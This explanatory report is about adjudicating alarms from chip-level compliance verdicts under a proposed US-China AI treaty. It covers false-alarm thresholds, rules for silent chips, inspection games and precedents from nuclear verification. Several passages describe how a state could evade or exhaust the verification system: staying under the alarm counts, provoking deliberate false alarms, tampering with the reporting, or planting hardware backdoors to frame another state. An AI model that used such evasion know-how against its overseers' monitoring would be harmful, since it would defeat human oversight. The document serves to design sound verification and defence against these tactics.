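# Adjudicating a failed or disputed hardware compliance verdict under an AI treaty

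## What a chip's compliance verdict says, and what an alarm can mean

Hardware verification is a proposed way for states to check each other's promises about AI through the chips that do the computing. Large AI systems need thousands of specialised chips, called accelerators, running for months, and states can count and inspect chips far more easily than data or algorithms. Under the proposals, each chip or a device attached to it would check what the chip has been doing and send a short signed message, called the verdict, stating whether the chip's owner kept a treaty rule. The state whose chips send the verdict is the prover, and the state or international body that receives and checks it is the verifier. In a treaty between rivals, each side would usually be both prover and verifier.

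An alarm is either a verdict of noncompliance or a long silence. Silence means a chip that should report sends nothing, or sends something the verifier cannot validate.

No treaty of this kind is in force, so any account of how to handle an alarm relies on published designs for AI verification, engineering data from existing chips and data centers, and the record of chemical, nuclear and biological arms control.

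### Where the talks stand in December 2026

The United States and China have a government dialogue on AI but no treaty. Their first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says this was mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran the channel, without institutions that had technical capacity and authority over advanced models.

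Beijing announced a new AI dialogue as an outcome of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The two countries held the first session in September as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington for a summit that ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In a fact sheet that night, however, the White House promised another round of the dialogue by November and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave a matching Chinese account. An alarm at a monitored data center would be an obvious use for such a channel. But it was unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

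The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, where Trump opposed global AI rules and Xi urged coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported his remarks and said the next meeting would be in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) stressed. Asia Society had expected a process of at least one to two years that would lead to expert channels and narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single arms-control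 treaty, and nothing that happened in the autumn contradicts that forecast.

The technical designs are well ahead of the diplomacy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programs. On November 24, 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which discusses three complementary approaches and warns that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

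### How a chip produces a verdict

A compliance verdict starts with a measurement. The measurement can come from inside the chip, where the firmware and operating system log what the chip runs, or from a device beside it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes the second approach, using the electric current that an NVIDIA H200 accelerator draws. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers a whole cluster's network traffic. It offers the fingerprints as raw evidence of how a site used its chips, and leaves whether that use was allowed to a later check.

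The main advantage of sensors and network taps is that engineers can fit them to existing chips, but they provide less information. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a retrofitted power meter or bandwidth monitor can authenticate its own readings and show that nobody has tampered with it, but it can't verify anything internal to the computation. Features inside the chip provide the most information, but Baker and colleagues say they have a severe security problem: the verifier has to trust a chip that an untrusted supplier may have made.

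Next, a program compares the measurement with a rule, which has to be something a program can compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on the computing used in a training run, as a stand-in for better goals that the field does not yet know how to check. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification equipment, gives other examples, such as a rule that the chips never train new models, or that they run a particular model that has passed agreed tests. Many rules also need something to compare the measurement against. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, the prover confidentially declares what its large clusters are doing, and the verifier checks that the declarations are true and complete.

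The chip then signs the result with its private key, a secret number unique to that chip. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed the result and that nobody has altered it since. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relays a design in which the manufacturer fuses keys into the chip and a feature called secure boot lets the chip start only with signed firmware. Hourly signing need not take much computing time. In *KNOX* (2026), a system for checking generative models against regulations, the hardware certifies once a signing key created at startup, and that key then signs each later record with one quick operation in memory.

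Finally, the verifier checks whether the signature belongs to a registered chip, whether the chip was running approved software, and whether the message is new or a copy of an earlier one. A cryptographic proof that settles these points is called an attestation.

An attestation gives the verifier grounds for believing that a message is genuine, and the verdict is the content of that message. A flawless attestation of a "noncompliant" verdict proves that approved software on a known chip produced the verdict, but not that the sensor read correctly, that the software had no bugs, or that any forbidden training took place. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) adds that attestation shifts what the parties must trust to the chip vendor's endorsements and the verifier's independence.

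Parts of this chain already exist. NVIDIA, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets an agreed program run on private data and release only its results. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. Amodo is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs racks of H100 servers as a test bed, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes its failures and successes.

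Experts disagree widely about how hard a finished mechanism would be to build. Estimates in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. A reliable signed verdict is therefore an assumption taken from the proposals, and no engineer has yet shown one working against a hostile state.

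### Why the message is so short

A chip could report much more than a one-word verdict, but no prover would accept that, because the extra detail could expose secrets. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are nearly the model itself, so anyone who copies them has the product. States have secrets of their own, and Harack and colleagues plan for the hard case, in which the treaty covers sensitive AI work by militaries and intelligence agencies. They call the resulting conflict the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that would prove compliance may also make the state less secure.

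Limiting the output to "pass" or "fail" removes most of the danger because, as Baker and colleagues observe, a test with so little output has little bandwidth for leaking secrets. A data center with 100,000 chips, each giving one yes-or-no answer an hour, releases at most 2.4 million bits, or 300 kilobytes, a day. Leaking a model of one trillion bytes at that rate would take about 9,000 years, provided that nothing else in the messages can vary.

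A verdict this short becomes a problem when it is "fail", because the verifier does not learn which program ran, who ordered it, how long it ran or how far it exceeded the limit. If a fuller log exists, it is on the prover's premises, and asking to see it reopens the dispute over secrets that the short verdict had avoided.

The accused state may not know much more, and may not even know which test its chip failed. Some tests work only if the prover cannot read them, since a prover who knows the questions can arrange to pass while still breaking the rule. Baker and colleagues present this as a tradeoff, because showing the prover more of the tests makes cheating easier.

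Satellites and intelligence services can roughly track a rival's investment in chips and power stations, but they do not reliably reveal what the chips are computing, so Harack and colleagues put little weight on unilateral methods for this purpose.

### The example site

An invented data center makes the difficulty concrete. It holds 100,000 accelerators. Each can perform 10^15 operations (single steps of arithmetic) a second, and on average achieves 40% of that, a share known as its utilisation. Each sends a verdict every hour. The treaty bans undeclared training runs of more than 10^24 operations. One formula gives the amount of computing that any group of chips can do:

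operations = chips × speed × utilisation × time

Speed is in operations per second and time is in seconds. For the whole site over one hour, the total is 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600, or 1.44 × 10^23 operations.

| Chips at work | Operations in one hour | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 × 10^18 | 79 years |
| 12 | 1.73 × 10^19 | 6.6 years |
| 2,000 (one hall) | 2.88 × 10^21 | 14.5 days |
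| 100,000 (whole site) | 1.44 × 10^23 | 6.9 hours |

Twelve chips in one hall report a breach. Then all 2,000 chips in that hall, including those 12, stop reporting. The other 98,000 chips keep reporting that they are compliant.

No single chip could break this rule in a human working life, so the hourly verdict has to use a narrower test than the treaty's. The example assumes that a chip reports a breach if, during the past hour, it did training work that belongs to no declared run. Twelve such reports suggest that an undeclared run exists, but they don't show how large it is. The run would need more than six years to reach the limit if it used only those 12 chips, but if it used the hall, which is the part of the site that has stopped reporting, it would need two weeks.

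### What could have caused the alarm

At least six explanations fit these events. They come from applying the risks described in AI verification proposals to this example. Nobody has operated such a system under a treaty, so there is no record of how often each one occurs.

1. The state broke the rule. It ordered a secret training run in the hall, 12 chips detected the run, and the operator cut off the reports before more could follow.
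2. A company broke the rule without the state's knowledge. The owner of the data center, or a customer renting its chips, started the run, and the government learned of it when the verifier did.
3. Hardware or software failed. A bad update made 12 chips mistake permitted work for training, for example, and the switch that carried the hall's messages then broke down.
4. The operator tampered with the reporting system. It may have done so to hide forbidden training, or to hide something that the treaty permits and the state wants to keep secret, such as military work.
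5. Someone framed the state. In a frame-up a third party, an insider or the accuser itself tampers with the equipment so that a compliant state appears to be in breach.
6. The verifier made a mistake or acted in bad faith. It misread sound messages, or it wanted an excuse to get inside the building.

The second explanation matters because a treaty binds states, while companies own and rent out many of the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report violations as a partial answer. A cloud provider or host government can reasonably expect to notice a violation on its own premises before a foreign verifier does, so its failure to report would count against it. This duty helps only if the provider could have noticed the violation, and a provider that sells confidential computing has promised customers not to look at their workloads.

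To frame a compliant prover, someone would need a way into the hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls for multilateral audits of hardware and software to give confidence that they contain no secret backdoors, and for tighter supply chains so that nobody can manipulate chips before they reach a secure site. The Board is mostly concerned with provers who cheat, but a backdoor that can force a false "compliant" verdict could in principle also force a false "noncompliant" one, and a thief with a chip's private key could sign either verdict.

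A mistake by the verifier can make working chips appear silent. Such mistakes are easy to overlook because the word "silence" suggests that the chips are at fault. Suppose the operator installs an approved software update in a hall of 2,000 chips, and the verifier forgets to add the new version to its list. The verifier's computers would then reject every message from that hall and record all the chips there as silent, even though they were running normally and reporting on time.

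The choice of how to interpret a gap in the messages can decide the case in advance. *KNOX* accepts a consistent record without a valid hardware attestation as an unfinished run, but treats any gap in the sequence, or any mismatch, as a sign of tampering. That rule is reasonable for a regulator's test environment, but in the example it would count a few hours of messages lost to a broken network switch as evidence against the state.

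The 12 breach reports and the silence may also have separate causes. An honest operator who sees 12 reports of a breach that makes no sense might well shut down the whole hall to look for the fault. An operator hiding a run would have reason to shut it down too, and in both cases the verifier would receive 12 messages and then nothing.

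## Setting the alarm threshold and the tolerable rate of false alarms

The 12 reports at the example site could come from a secret training run or from a routine fault, so the treaty needs a rule for how much evidence justifies an alarm. Any rule will sometimes be wrong, either through a false positive (an alarm when nobody broke the treaty) or a false negative (a breach that sets off no alarm).

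For any given test, reducing false alarms increases missed violations, and vice versa. Suppose the software on each chip scores every hour of work by how closely it resembles undeclared training. Scores average 40 for permitted work and 70 for undeclared training, and each set follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The chip reports a breach when the score passes a threshold. Because the two curves overlap, raising the threshold causes fewer false alarms but leaves more undeclared training unreported.

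| Threshold score | False positives per verdict | False positives a year at the site | Share of undeclared training hours reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.3% | 20 million | 84% |
| 70 | 0.13% | 1.2 million | 50% |
| 87.5 | 1 in a million | 876 | 4% |
| 99.8 | 1.1 in a billion | 1 | 0.15% |

These scores are hypothetical, but every imperfect test has this kind of tradeoff. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) plots the chance of accusing a guilty state against the chance of accusing an innocent one. The quality of the test determines the curve, and the government using the test chooses a point on it. A government could reach a 100% detection rate without any equipment by accusing the other side every time. O'Neill objects to rating a verification system by its detection rate alone, as US officials did in 1979, when "high confidence" meant a 90%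 to 100% chance of detecting a violation.

### The number of verdicts

The example site sends 2.4 million verdicts a day, or 876 million a year. If one verdict in a million is a false positive, the verifier gets 876 false alarms a year, more than two a day. To get only one a year, it needs a false-positive rate of about 1.1 in a billion. The site is invented, and nobody has measured the false-positive rate of a chip verdict under a treaty.

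Nuclear inspectors accept a much higher probability of a false alarm per test. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) gives 1% as an example of a suitably small false-alarm probability. At a plant where inspectors run one such test a year, that means one false alarm a century on average. Applying the same 1% to every hourly verdict at the example site would produce 8.8 million false alarms a year.

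### What one alarm is worth

Suppose the verifier does get the rate down to one false alarm a year. It still needs to know how likely it is that a year with an alarm was a year with a breach. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

chance of a breach, given an alarm = p × D ÷ (p × D + (1 − p) × F)

Here p is the chance of a breach, estimated before any alarm, D is the chance of an alarm in a year with a breach, and F is the chance of an alarm in a year without one. In this example, p is 1% and D is 95%. A site that averages one random false alarm a year will have none in 37% of years, so F is 63%.

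In a hypothetical 10,000 years of operation at sites like this one, the verifier follows each alarm with up to two further tests. Each test detects 90% of real breaches and wrongly fails 5% of compliant sites.

| Evidence so far | Years with a breach | Years without one | Chance of a real breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| An alarm | 95 | 6,258 | 1.5% |
| An alarm and one failed test | 86 | 313 | 21% |
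| An alarm and two failed tests | 77 | 16 | 83% |

An alarm alone therefore justifies further investigation but is very weak grounds for an accusation. The two extra tests provide nearly all the evidence, although neither is especially accurate.

The 83% depends on the tests being independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. If they all rely on the same firmware, and a bug in it makes permitted work look like training, a compliant site that sets off the alarm because of the bug will also fail both further tests. Even if the bug causes only one in 20 of the false alarms, 313 compliant years will fail every test because of it, and another 15 will do so because of ordinary errors. With 77 real breaches and 328 false ones, the chance that a failure on every test reflects a real breach falls from 83% to 19%.

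Harack and colleagues suggest a design that would help, though their main aim is to make tampering harder. It adds parallel streams of evidence, such as power use, heat and sound, each of which could have its own hardware root of trust, the protected component that holds the keys. Even with separate hardware, a single mistaken idea of what training looks like could corrupt every result if one team writes the software that interprets all the streams, or trains it all on the same examples.

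### Counting reports across a site

The verifier can cut false alarms without a better chip because it doesn't need to act on a single chip's report. One chip would take 79 years to break the example treaty's limit, so the treaty could define an alarm as four or more chips at one site reporting a breach in the same hour.

At a false-positive rate of one in a million, the site averages one mistaken report every ten hours. Random errors would produce three reports in the same hour slightly more than once a year, and four in the same hour about once in 30 years. A secret run on all 2,000 chips in a hall would produce about 80 reports an hour, since at that threshold each chip reports 4% of its hours of undeclared training. If the verifier instead used the strictest threshold in the first table without counting reports, the same run would produce about three reports an hour, and there would be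 a false alarm every year. The site rule is a better test by O'Neill's definition because it allows both fewer false alarms and more detections.

The chance that random errors would produce 12 reports in one hour is about 2 in 10^21, so the verifier can rule out random errors. If a secret run was the cause, 12 reports at a rate of 4% suggest roughly 300 chips, which would need about three months to reach the limit. However, the verifier cannot use the count to distinguish a secret run from a fault that affects many chips at once, such as a bad software update.

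A patient violator would try to stay under the hourly count. Suppose it disguises the training so well that each chip sends a report in only one hour out of 20,000. A run on 2,000 chips then adds one report every ten hours, and the four-report rule has a 2% chance of catching the run before it reaches the limit. Over a fortnight, the site sends about 67 reports instead of the usual 34. If the verifier also raises an alarm at 53 reports in a fortnight, random errors will set off that alarm about once in 30 years, and it will catch this run 97% of the time, although the run will be almost finished by then.

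A sequential test can shorten the wait. The verifier keeps a running score, raises it when the latest verdicts look more like a breach, lowers it when they look more like permitted work, and stops as soon as the score crosses a limit. The limit has to allow for repeated checking, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. A verifier that ran a fresh test every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, would have a 46% chance of at least one in a year.

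### The IAEA's conventions

The IAEA has faced the same problem for decades. Its glossary distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a large amount of nuclear material at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes many small amounts.

To find missing material, the agency compares the amount recorded in a plant's books with the amount measured there. The difference is never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors treat it as statistically significant when it is more than two or three standard deviations from zero. If the errors follow a bell curve and nothing is missing, the difference will exceed two standard deviations 4.6% of the time and three standard deviations 0.27% of the time.

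The IAEA plans its samples around detection probabilities of 20% (low), 50% (medium) and 90% (high). Even at the high level, inspectors may miss one case in ten, and the real figure can be worse because an inspector may pick the right item but fail to measure that anything is wrong with it. The agency also defines how much material it is trying to detect. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

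These conventions work less well at large plants. According to Cochran (2005), *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the unexplained difference at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel is typically 0.5% to 1% of the amount it handles. For a pilot plant processing 80 tonnes of fuel a year, that is half to one significant quantity. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, and Cochran estimates that a state could take a significant quantity from a large plant in about a month without detection.

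An AI treaty would have the same problem if it relied on accounting for a site's total computing. The example site performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year, so a 1% error in that total would hide 12 forbidden runs. Accounts of total use might still be a helpful cross-check, but a site this large needs a test for the forbidden run itself.

### When the violator knows the threshold

A government chooses whether to cheat, and it will study the verification system before it decides. The calculation with Bayes' rule left this out by treating the 1% chance of a breach as fixed, like the failure rate of a fan. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) uses inspection games, mathematical models in which an inspector checks a party that acts strategically and may have an interest in breaking its obligations. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020)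 notes that this distinguishes inspection from quality control in a factory, where there is no adversary.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works out when a state will comply. A state that cheats makes a gain if the inspector misses it and pays a penalty if the inspector catches it. A state that complies gets nothing, except that each false alarm costs it something in disruption and suspicion. It will comply if:

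chance of missing a breach < (penalty − false-alarm cost × chance of a false alarm) ÷ (penalty + gain)

Suppose a state gains 30 from an undetected breach, loses 10 if it is caught, and loses 2 from a false alarm. With no false alarms, the inspector must catch more than 75% of breaches to deter them. With a 63% chance of a false alarm, it must catch more than 78%, because false alarms hurt honest states and so make honesty less attractive.

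If the inspector may also choose not to inspect, and cannot change its false-alarm rate, then full compliance is not a stable outcome. Once the inspector is sure that the state complies, inspecting can only harm it through false alarms, so it stops. The state can then cheat without being caught, which gives the inspector a reason to start again. In equilibrium, the state cheats some of the time, and it cheats more often when false alarms are more frequent or do the inspector more harm.

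The result improves when the inspector always inspects, chooses its own false-alarm rate and credibly announces it. The inspector then does best with the lowest rate at which the state still prefers to comply, and the state does comply. This suggests that a treaty's verifier should reduce false alarms until any further reduction would make cheating worthwhile, and publish the rate.

If deterrence works perfectly, every alarm is false, and the verifier, knowing this, has no apparent reason to follow one up. O'Neill makes this criticism of earlier models with announced thresholds, which assume that a government will go through with an accusation it does not believe. He thinks it safer not to assume this unless something forces the government to keep its word. An AI treaty could ensure follow-up by opening an inquiry automatically whenever the evidence crosses the threshold, with no vote and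 no accusation.

In O'Neill's model, a better test can make an alarm less convincing. In one example, a government replaces a poor test with a much better one, and the chance that the other side cheats falls from 53% to 12%. Because cheating is now less likely, the government is only 50% sure that a violation took place when the new test signals one, compared with 63% under the old test. Negotiators who demand that every alarm be unambiguous could therefore reject the better system.

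### Could a prover wear the verifier down?

A prover could deliberately trigger false alarms instead of trying to evade the test. It could run harmless programs that look like training and cooperate with every inquiry until the verifier stops asking about the alarms.

This is a serious worry because a prover that provokes 50 harmless alarms a year would lower the chance that any one alarm is real to about 0.02%. Two failed tests would then raise that chance to only 6%, and it would take four to raise it above 90%.

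Deliberately provoking false alarms also has drawbacks for the prover. Each alarm gives the verifier a reason to ask about the prover's data center, and the harmless programs have to resemble the eventual violation closely, or the verifier will learn to tell them apart. The prover also risks triggering more alarms than chance would explain. At a site expected to average one false alarm a year, random errors will produce five or more in only 0.4% of years. A treaty could therefore set a yearly allowance and require the prover to explain any excess, even if none of the alarms turned out to be real.

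The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, is a precedent for such an allowance. It limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The encyclopedia article *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* describes an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. They would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations.

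An allowance does not help a verifier that cannot investigate every alarm. If it has the staff to investigate one alarm in five and picks them at random, a violator whose run sets off one alarm has a 20% chance of being caught. In the example above, the verifier had to catch 78% of breaches. The false-alarm rate therefore has to match the number of investigations the verifier can carry out, which will be smaller if the treaty caps inspections.

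### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so some events would need an on-site inspection. The Soviets offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both figures as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and says that neither came from a technical expert.

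The changes in the American figure support him. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, from March 1963, reported that the United States first answered the Soviet offer by demanding 10 to 12 inspections, then lowered the demand to 10 and finally to seven, all within a few weeks. American negotiators said they based the number on the number of unidentifiable seismic events. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, Fedorenko replied for the Soviet side that Washington had already cut an earlier quota in half, and that this proved the quota had no foundation.

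Better seismology leaves fewer events unexplained and so justifies fewer visits, but it could not show that seven inspections a year were enough and three were too few. Suppose there were 50 unexplained events in a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose at random would have a 6% chance of visiting the right place with three inspections and a 14% chance with seven. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious events, but how much better depends on how well the violator can imitate an earthquake. Whether either chance would deter Moscow also depended on what it stood to gain from a secret test, which seismology could not measure.

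The dispute produced some of the earliest work on inspection games. O'Neill credits this work to Harold Kuhn, Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler, who studied how an inspector should use a fixed quota of visits when each visit now leaves fewer to deter later violations. The talks failed to produce a full ban, partly because of other disagreements, including over inspection procedures. Both sides also knew that inspectors could spy. The treaty the parties signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only category that needed inspections.

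### The argument over 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty set a precise limit, but the two sides still argued for years about whether Soviet tests exceeded it. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the strength of the waves it sends through the ground. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the pattern of tests at the Shagan River site in Kazakhstan strongly suggested violations, and that some tests appeared to be in the range of 300 kilotons. It criticized the Carter administration for avoiding a confrontation in 1977 by introducing a correction for "path bias", which lowered the estimates until the tests seemed to comply.

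The correction had a scientific basis. Seismic waves travel more easily through the rock under the Soviet site than under the American site in Nevada, so a Soviet test produced a higher magnitude at distant stations than an American test of the same yield. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that failing to account properly for such differences had led to overestimates of yield and incorrect claims of Soviet cheating. Because the seismic scale is logarithmic, a small correction to the magnitude greatly changes the estimated yield. Magnitude rises by roughly 0.75 when the yield increases tenfold, so subtracting a little over 0.2 from the magnitude halves the estimated yield, for example from 300 kilotons to 150.

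O'Neill notes that random error could also make an explosion of exactly 150 kilotons measure 200. In a 1988 report on seismic verification, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) treated the accuracy of yield measurements as a technical question that contributes to the political debate over Soviet compliance.

The two governments ended the dispute by improving the measurements. They held joint experiments, and Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on June 1, 1990, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiments' success with the treaty's ratification that December, 16 years after it was signed. The treaty's protocol provided for data exchanges and a way of measuring yield besides seismology.

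This suggests that the parties to an AI treaty should test the verdicts before relying on them. Each side could run agreed workloads, some permitted and some forbidden, on the other's hardware and measure how often the verdicts are wrong. A classifier tuned on American chips might flag permitted work on Chinese ones, much as formulas based on nuclear tests in Nevada misjudged the yields of Soviet tests in Kazakhstan.

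### Who should set the number

Engineers can measure how the two kinds of error trade off, but they cannot say which point is right, because that depends on how bad each mistake would be. O'Neill's rule for a rational government is to accuse when accusing has the higher expected value. In its simplest form, that means accusing when the probability of a breach is greater than:

cost of a false accusation ÷ (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed breach)

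A government that thinks a missed breach is four times as bad as a false accusation should accuse once the probability of a breach reaches 20%. In the example, an alarm and one failed test are just enough to reach it. A government that thinks a false accusation is four times as bad as a missed breach should wait for 80%, which takes a second failed test.

Governments also start from different expectations. One that put the chance of a breach at 20% before the alarm would be 99% sure after two failed tests, while one that started at 0.1% would be only 33% sure. Both would be reasoning correctly from the same evidence, so governments can agree on the data and still disagree on the verdict. How certain they must be therefore depends partly on how much they distrust each other.

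The Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations judged verification by whether it would allow a timely response to any militarily significant cheating. O'Neill prefers this standard, and it seems the better one for AI as well because it ties the alarm threshold to the size of run that would matter. Some will object that the stakes with AI are too high to accept any doubt, but no verification system could meet that demand. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns against planning verification around the worst case and says the main obstacles to robust nuclear verification have been political. Daley expects domestic opponents to use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance, and more assurance usually means exposing more secrets.

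In 1977, a standing group of technical experts recommended detection and false-alarm figures to the IAEA, which accepted them, according to Cochran, as provisional guidelines, not requirements. An AI treaty could divide the work similarly, with its technical secretariat measuring the error rates and proposing a threshold, and its political council adopting one. The threshold for opening an inquiry can be much lower than the standard of proof for finding a party guilty.

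Whoever sets the tolerable false-alarm rate should do so before the first alarm. The IAEA fixes its false-alarm probability before it runs a test, and an AI treaty also needs an agreed procedure for changing the figure later. The path-bias correction was scientifically reasonable, but one government made it alone after the suspicious results had come in, and critics saw it as a favor to Moscow.

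## Deciding whether a silent chip is broken or in breach

The 2,000 chips in the silent hall send no messages to score against a threshold, so the verifier has to judge them by how many there are, how long they stay silent and what traces they leave. Chips in large clusters break every day for ordinary reasons. The treaty therefore needs a rule for silence that neither treats every fault as a breach nor lets the prover switch off reporting at will.

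### What an innocent silence leaves behind

This table includes the five most obvious innocent reasons a chip might go silent. The signs of broken hardware come from engineering data, and the other entries are inferences from how attestation works.

| Cause | Which chips fall silent | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Dead chip | One chip, or all those in its server | An error code, little or no power use, and a part that fails again on a test bench |
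| Network outage | All chips behind one switch or cable, in the same minute | Stored verdicts that arrive late but in an unbroken sequence |
| Expired certificate (the file that vouches for a chip's key until a set date) | All chips with the same expiry date | Messages that still arrive but fail validation |
| Failed update | Chips in the order in which the operator updated them | Start-up records of software that is not on the approved list |
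| Maintenance | The servers named in an advance notice | A work order, a planned drop in power use, and a return on schedule |

Error codes are the most specific of these traces. When a GPU (the most common kind of accelerator) fails, NVIDIA's driver writes a numbered code to the server's log. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200s, matches codes to remedies. Code 79 means the server has lost contact with the GPU and needs a reboot. Codes 145 and 149 mean a fault in the links between GPUs, which requires a GPU reset. Code 94 means a memory error that the hardware contained, so restarting the program is enough.

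The verifier cannot tell from error codes alone whether something broke. Network cards and optical cables can fail without producing a code, and an operator hiding a training run could write a false entry because the log is on its own computer. The verifier can put more weight on evidence the operator cannot easily invent, such as a sealed power meter's readings or the broken part itself.

Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the causes of interruptions at a much larger scale. It lists 678 unexpected interruptions to a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 23% of them, maintenance 6%, and network switches and cables 5%. The listing of maintenance as unexpected suggests that the people running a job don't always hear about planned work on its machines. If a treaty excuses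 maintenance only when the prover gives notice, the notice has to come from whoever schedules the work.

### How often chips fail

Published failure rates differ by a factor of almost three when scaled to the 100,000 chips of the example site.

| Source | What it measured | Equivalent at the example site |
|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 29 a day, with eight chips per server |
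| Lablup, 504 GPUs in 2025 | 17 failures in 55 days | 61 a day |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | One failure every 18 minutes | 80 a day |

An older, better-known figure falls in the middle of this range. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, which scales to about 47 a day. The calculations below use 47.

All these figures measure interruptions to training, which are not quite the same as chips going silent. A software bug can stop a training job while every chip keeps reporting, and an expired certificate can silence a chip that is training normally. Five of Lablup's 17 failures were events such as slow performance, which do not necessarily stop a chip from sending its verdict. Before relying on a failure rate in a treaty, the parties would have to measure how often attestation itself fails.

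The rate of network faults is harder to estimate. *MCCL* (2026) repeats an estimate that if each link between a server and its switch failed once in five years, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure in under half an hour. That would be about 55 failures a day. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) quotes a far lower rate that Alibaba reported from its own data centers, where 0.057% of links failed each month. At that rate, a cluster of the same size would have about two failures a day. Alibaba also reported serious errors or crashes in 0.051% of its rack switches each month. Switch failures matter more for a treaty because one switch can silence many chips at once.

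Some servers fail far more often than others. At Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) found that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair. A verifier that sees the same server fall silent five times in a month may therefore be seeing a faulty machine rather than a breach. Failure rates also change between generations of chip. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, the H100 goes less than a third as long between memory errors as the older A100. An allowance for failures based on one generation could be badly wrong for the next.

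### Three rules for silence

Under the strictest rule, any silence counts as a breach. This removes the incentive to switch off the reporting, but at 47 faults a day it would produce about 17,000 breaches a year at a site where nobody had done anything wrong. The verifier would have to ignore nearly all of them, and the prover could then accuse it of bias whenever it acted on one.

The opposite rule presumes a fault until the verifier shows otherwise. This is fair to honest operators, but a violator need only unplug the reporting system and start training. The silent hall could finish a forbidden run in two weeks, and the verifier would have to prove a breach in that time without the system's reports.

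A third approach is to allow each state a fixed number of unexplained chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip silent for one hour). Within that allowance, the verifier records the silence and asks for routine explanations. Once the state has used it up, any further silence triggers an alarm, whatever the cause. The verifier doesn't have to decide whether a chip is broken before acting, because the allowance limits how much forbidden work the silent chips could have done.

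### Working out the allowance

At the speed of the example site's chips, the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations equals about 694,000 chip-hours. An allowance of 1% is about 6,900 chip-hours, enough for 10^22 operations.

That figure has some support in a published draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow smaller runs without approval. A prover that spent its whole 1% allowance on secret training would therefore have done only what the draft allows without approval.

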